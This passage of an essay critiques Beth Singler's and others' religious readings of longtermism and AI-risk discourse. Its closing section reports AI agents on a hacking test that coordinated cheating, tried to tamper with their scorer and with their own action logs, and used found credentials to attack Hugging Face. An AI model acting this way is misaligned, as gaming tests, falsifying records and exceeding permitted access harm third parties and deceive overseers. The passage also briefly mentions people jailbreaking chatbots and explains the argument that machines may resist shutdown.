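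Two further ideas support the last step. The first is that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including a stupid one such as making as many paperclips as possible. The second is that nearly any goal gives a machine reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, because both help it achieve that goal. Each of these steps is open to dispute, but none requires the machine to feel anything, just as a chess program doesn't need feelings to capture a queen.

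Singler may have been describing the version in the newspapers. Her editors, Campbell and Cheong, made a similar connection in their introduction, which puts Geoffrey Hinton's warning about extinction beside the claim by Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, that the company's AI had become sentient. Both men belong in a study of public fears about AI. But "fully sentient" is a mistake as an account of what longtermists believe, and it makes the machine seem more godlike than it is in their argument.

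Singler's claim about the "certain voices" is better supported. She says that the people who tell this story also want to guide AI regulation in a way that leaves contemporary capitalism undisturbed. Three of the signatories were running companies building the technology they warned about. Häggström concedes that the heads of these companies pay "at least lip service" to safety and race ahead anyway. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, goes further and argues that the threat of apocalypse drives people in the TESCREAL movements to build superintelligence first. If the danger is enormous and somebody will build superintelligence regardless, each company can justify trying to be the one that does.

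But the statement proposed no regulation, and most of its signatories did not run AI companies. Her description also doesn't fit people like Yudkowsky, who want the research to stop. They aren't offering to control the god on everyone's behalf, and a halt would cost the companies a lot of money. According to Häggström, talk of slowing AI down was more or less taboo among safety researchers, who were afraid of sounding like Luddites, and the taboo began to lift only around 2022. Singler's criticism would have fitted these researchers better a few years before she made it.

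## Salvation, rival camps and the "secular religion" claim, 2024 to 2026

### The textbook

Singler's 2024 textbook, *Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, seems not to discuss longtermism at length, though it was her best opportunity to do so. The first half covers how established religions reject, adopt or adapt to AI. The second has chapters on transhumanism, new AI religions and posthumanism, which asks what might come after the human. Lemasters's chapter-by-chapter review, *Beth Singler, Religion and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), doesn't mention longtermism, effective altruism or TESCREAL. The summary of the book that Singler and Eiviler published a year later doesn't mention them either, so if the terms appear in the book, they are probably marginal.

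The chapter on transhumanism comes closest. Singler argues there that transhumanists reject religion while adopting its rhetoric and its "eschatological frameworks". One of her cases is the digital afterlife, in which a person lives on inside a computer. Drawing on this case, Lemasters asks who would own such a heaven and suggests that a company like Meta might.

This is salvation in a fairly traditional sense, because the believer lives forever. Longtermism doesn't promise its supporters eternal life. Someone who pays for pandemic research because of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives can expect to die before nearly all of those people are born. Some longtermists hope to upload their minds, but the argument applies equally to those who don't, so Singler's findings about transhumanists may not hold for them.

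Other people have made the connection for her. The reading list for *The Church that wants to build God*, an episode of David Zvi Kalman's podcast about the book, puts Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL directly after her article on Roko's Basilisk.

### From small groups to government

The 2025 chapter mentions longtermists briefly. Singler and Eiviler trace the idea of existential risk to "small ideological groups" of technologists and philosophers. They say it then became an academic field with its own institutions and funding, and later a story that shapes policy "at the highest levels".

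Their example is Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time, which proposed an international moratorium on training powerful AI and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Singler and Eiviler think this sounds like the Resistance in the Terminator films, although Yudkowsky had told Singler that he had no interest in that sort of science fiction. The article is an odd example of influence on policy, since no government is known to have adopted its proposal. The comparison with Terminator is also unconvincing, because states have threatened force over nuclear programmes for decades and people can think a treaty requires enforcement without having an apocalyptic imagination.

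The chapter also confuses two documents. It quotes the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, calls it a "pause letter", and presents Yudkowsky's article as a response to calls of this kind. A footnote links to the actual pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. Yudkowsky's article came out that same month, two months before the Center for AI Safety's sentence.

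The mistake matters because only the March letter made a specific demand, which was that companies pause training their largest systems for six months. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not sign that letter, but they did sign the May statement.

Singler and Eiviler call the letter "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that inflates what it criticises. For example, someone who warns that a chatbot will brainwash the electorate accepts the most flattering view of its persuasiveness. It is reasonable to suspect the company heads who signed the May statement of something similar, since warning that your product might end the world also implies that it is very powerful.

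Calling a warning "criti-hype" involves a judgement about what the machines can do, because a warning is hype only if it exaggerates. A methodological agnostic who declines to say whether the danger is real can't also say that people are exaggerating it. Singler could reply that even an accurate warning may help to sell the product, which is true, but "hype" is the wrong word for an accurate warning.

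The two authors give the "AI race" between countries, rather than extinction, as an example of a harmful story that hides immediate ethical concerns. The race is a better target because a government that believes in it has a reason to put off regulation now.

### Which side the longtermists are on

In 2023 Singler placed many TESCREAL voices in the AI Risk camp, with people who fear extinction. The 2025 chapter lists three divisions: utopians and dystopians, "long-termists and short-termists", and accelerationists and doomers. If the first group in each pair belongs together, longtermists fall with the utopians and accelerationists, though Singler may not have intended the pairs to correspond.

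Her essay *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, from the same year, is clearer. It identifies the existential risk community with the doomers, and later places longtermists beside the AI boomers, as people who look ahead to a possible posthuman future. In her account, longtermists have moved in two years from the side that fears AI to the side that is eager for it.

Both placings are partly right, because longtermists share a hope with the boomers and a fear with the doomers. The better the future someone hopes for, the more there is to lose. But boomers and doomers disagree about how dangerous AI is and how fast to build it, whereas longtermism is a view about how much future people matter, so a longtermist can take either side. Singler doesn't explain any of this. Someone who read only the 2025 essay might conclude that longtermists want AI built faster, even though some have spent their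 careers working on existential risk.

Singler's remark about salvation in the same essay is about policymakers, though it follows her comments on longtermism so closely that it is easy to misread as one of them. She says that policymakers increasingly urge accelerationist views on the public, presenting AI as the answer to climate change, disease and short lives, and that such talk relies on religious images, "AI as our 'salvation'". She doesn't name a policymaker or quote a speech. Some politicians surely do talk like this, but a minister who says that AI will speed up drug discovery is making an ordinary forecast, which we can check against the number of drugs discovered.

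When a Google engineer told her that today's AI is the worst we will ever have, Singler was similarly quick to call this a teleological view, meaning one in which history moves towards a goal. It may be, but the remark is also close to a truism, because people can keep using this year's system if next year's is worse.

At the end of the essay, Singler writes that she "might be closer to the apocalypse fearing AI Doomers" than one would expect. She fears that text from language models will crowd out human research and expertise, as bindweed strangles a garden, but she isn't worried about extinction here. She says that her position between hope and despair shifts with the issue, which suggests that "doomer" and "boomer" are poor names for whole groups of people.

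Most of the essay is about people who think a god-like AI has already arrived and is speaking to them through a chatbot. Singler receives new examples every week. Her recent talks also cover this subject, including one in August 2025 that connected new AI deities with stories about existential risk.

Singler and Eiviler describe a related group who push chatbots past their safeguards, hoping to make AI more benevolent. Some of the group's methods came from LessWrong. People in these circles are interested in "hyperstition", Nick Land's word for an idea that makes itself true. They try to bring about a benevolent AI by treating it as if it already existed.

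Longtermists who warn of extinction want people to act on the warning and prevent it from coming true. The biblical story of Jonah is a much better parallel for longtermism than the Millerites. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, they repented, and God spared it.

### The stronger claims of Torres and Epstein

Torres told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is in effect a "secular religion", and that doomers and accelerationists are in a "clash of eschatologies" within it. TESCREAL promises immortality, a paradise without suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens". The singularity resembles the Rapture, and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them offers a kind of resurrection. Torres says both camps want to settle space and build a civilisation across many galaxies, but disagree about when to build the machines.

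Singler has not said that longtermists belong to a religion, or that accelerationists belong to the same one. Nor has she argued, as Torres does, that this faith shaped all the major AI companies. Torres has some evidence of influence. Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI, and Anthropic's early backers had ties to effective altruism. But people can be influenced by an idea without holding it as a religious belief, and founders also had an ordinary financial reason to find powerful AI attractive, since it would be worth a great deal of money.

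Torres and Singler also divide the rival camps differently. Both of Torres's camps expect AI to transform everything. Singler's 2023 schism was between AI Risk and AI Ethics, and she compared the ethicists to believers who focus on work in the here and now. By that comparison, Torres, who shares many of the ethicists' complaints, would still belong to the religion Torres claims to have left. The 2025 chapter makes Singler's division less clear by quoting her earlier passage straight after the list that includes accelerationists and doomers, neither of which is known for concentrating on the here and now.

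Torres also makes an apocalyptic forecast, that any attempt to build this utopia will end in human extinction. If resembling religion were enough to discredit a forecast, it would discredit this one too. Torres and Brennan disagree partly about what counts as extinction or, in eschatological terms, who would be saved. Torres counts the replacement of humans by posthumans as extinction, whereas Brennan objects to Torres's contempt for people who think that an upload with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences might still be Brennan.

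Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, told Religion News Service that the camps resemble "sects or denominations" and that they "really want to convert us all". In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he argues that the tech world recycles religious tropes because humans evolved these patterns to cope with anxiety about death and the future. Singler's explanation is mostly historical. She thinks secular people pick up these stories from a largely Protestant culture. People from other cultures should arrive at much the same stories if Epstein is right, and at different ones if Singler is. She has told Farsight that people in other religions also interpret AI in terms of gods, which slightly favours Epstein, though they may be borrowing from their own traditions.

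Epstein is less careful than Singler about who believes what. He treats Roko's Basilisk as a larger and more influential community of belief than Levandowski's church, although most LessWrong users rejected the argument at once. His most convincing source, the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, told him that the resurrection and the singularity are "the same thing", but Cannon is openly religious, so his view doesn't help show that atheists are religious without knowing it.

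Such comparisons can also be hostile. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who had written about his fear that AI would cause human extinction. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. According to Religion News Service, AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. On the day of the attack, Andreessen wrote that the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson. His post fits the first two stages of a pattern Singler describes in her textbook, in which the public tends to fear a new religion, then stereotype it, and finally mock it.

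### Löwith, Blumenberg and the origin of an idea

Moynihan argues in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that even if these ideas do descend from Christianity, it would not follow that the danger is imaginary. He is a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he isn't neutral, but he concedes more than most defenders of the field would. For example, he thinks the distinction between an aligned superintelligence, which acts within human interests, and an unaligned one closely resembles a distinction made by late medieval theologians. They separated what God has chosen to do from everything that an all-powerful God could do, and the second category frightened them.

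The general argument is older than AI. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith claimed that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was Christian eschatology in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that the idea had developed as the apocalypse kept failing to arrive and people began to think of history as something they made themselves. Rather than simply being taken from Christianity, he argued, "progress" filled a role that Christianity had created and then left empty. On this view, modern people inherited their questions from religion, but their answers may still be good. When they go wrong, it is often because they try to answer a question as grandly as religion did.

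Moynihan also thinks the comparison tends to hide a difference between extinction and apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order by punishing the wicked and rewarding the righteous, whereas after an extinction the universe carries on with nobody in it to care about right and wrong.

But he thinks the inheritance can do harm. He worries about people who expect an aligned AI to bring history to a final and perfect state, which sounds to him like the Christian millennium. That worry also applies to the assumption behind Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, that the risk of extinction will stay close to zero. A longtermist influenced by the idea of a millennium may accept that assumption too easily. The comparison with religion is useful here because it helps us see which assumption to check. To check it, we would have to ask her what is supposed to keep the risk so low for so long, and her answer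 could be a good one even if her hope originally came from religion.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Some parts of the argument for AI risk can now be observed. In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent has to break into a program and capture a "flag" as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did instead. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a contractor from Redwood Research.

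Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, recounts the events in a summary under the same title. One agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board in a shared software cache. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, came to use the board to help one another cheat. Within four hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags. They wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they also tried to tamper with the scorer and the records of their own actions.

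One agent had found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It later designed a malicious upload that made the company's server return unrelated files. Hundreds of agents were using this method within hours, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

An anthropologist could find a lot of religious meaning in the vocabulary. The agents recruited "sacrificial" members, who ended their own runs to gather information for the "collective". But the files left Hugging Face's server regardless of whether the episode seems religious.

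The break-in supports one step in the case for AI risk, the claim that gathering resources helps a machine achieve almost any goal. These agents' goal was a good score on a test, and some of them joined the attack to obtain credentials and shared infrastructure. This evidence holds whether or not the people who predicted such behaviour drew on the Book of Revelation. Critics can also no longer dismiss as criti-hype the warning that agents may break out of a test and into another company's computers, because agents have now done so.

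It is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to score marks, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Getting files out of one company is also far easier than overpowering everyone who might try to stop you. Nearly all the data came from a single week, and the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the full extent of the intrusion. If ordinary precautions would have prevented the attack, it supports taking them more than it supports fearing the end of the world. What happened at Hugging Face also can't show how much weight philanthropists should give to people who don't exist yet.

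The case makes it harder to treat AI Risk and AI Ethics as separate camps. One company's agents broke into another company's servers, a present harm of the kind that ethicists want firms to answer for. The agents did this by pursuing a narrow goal through means nobody had authorised, which is the behaviour that people worried about extinction had warned about.
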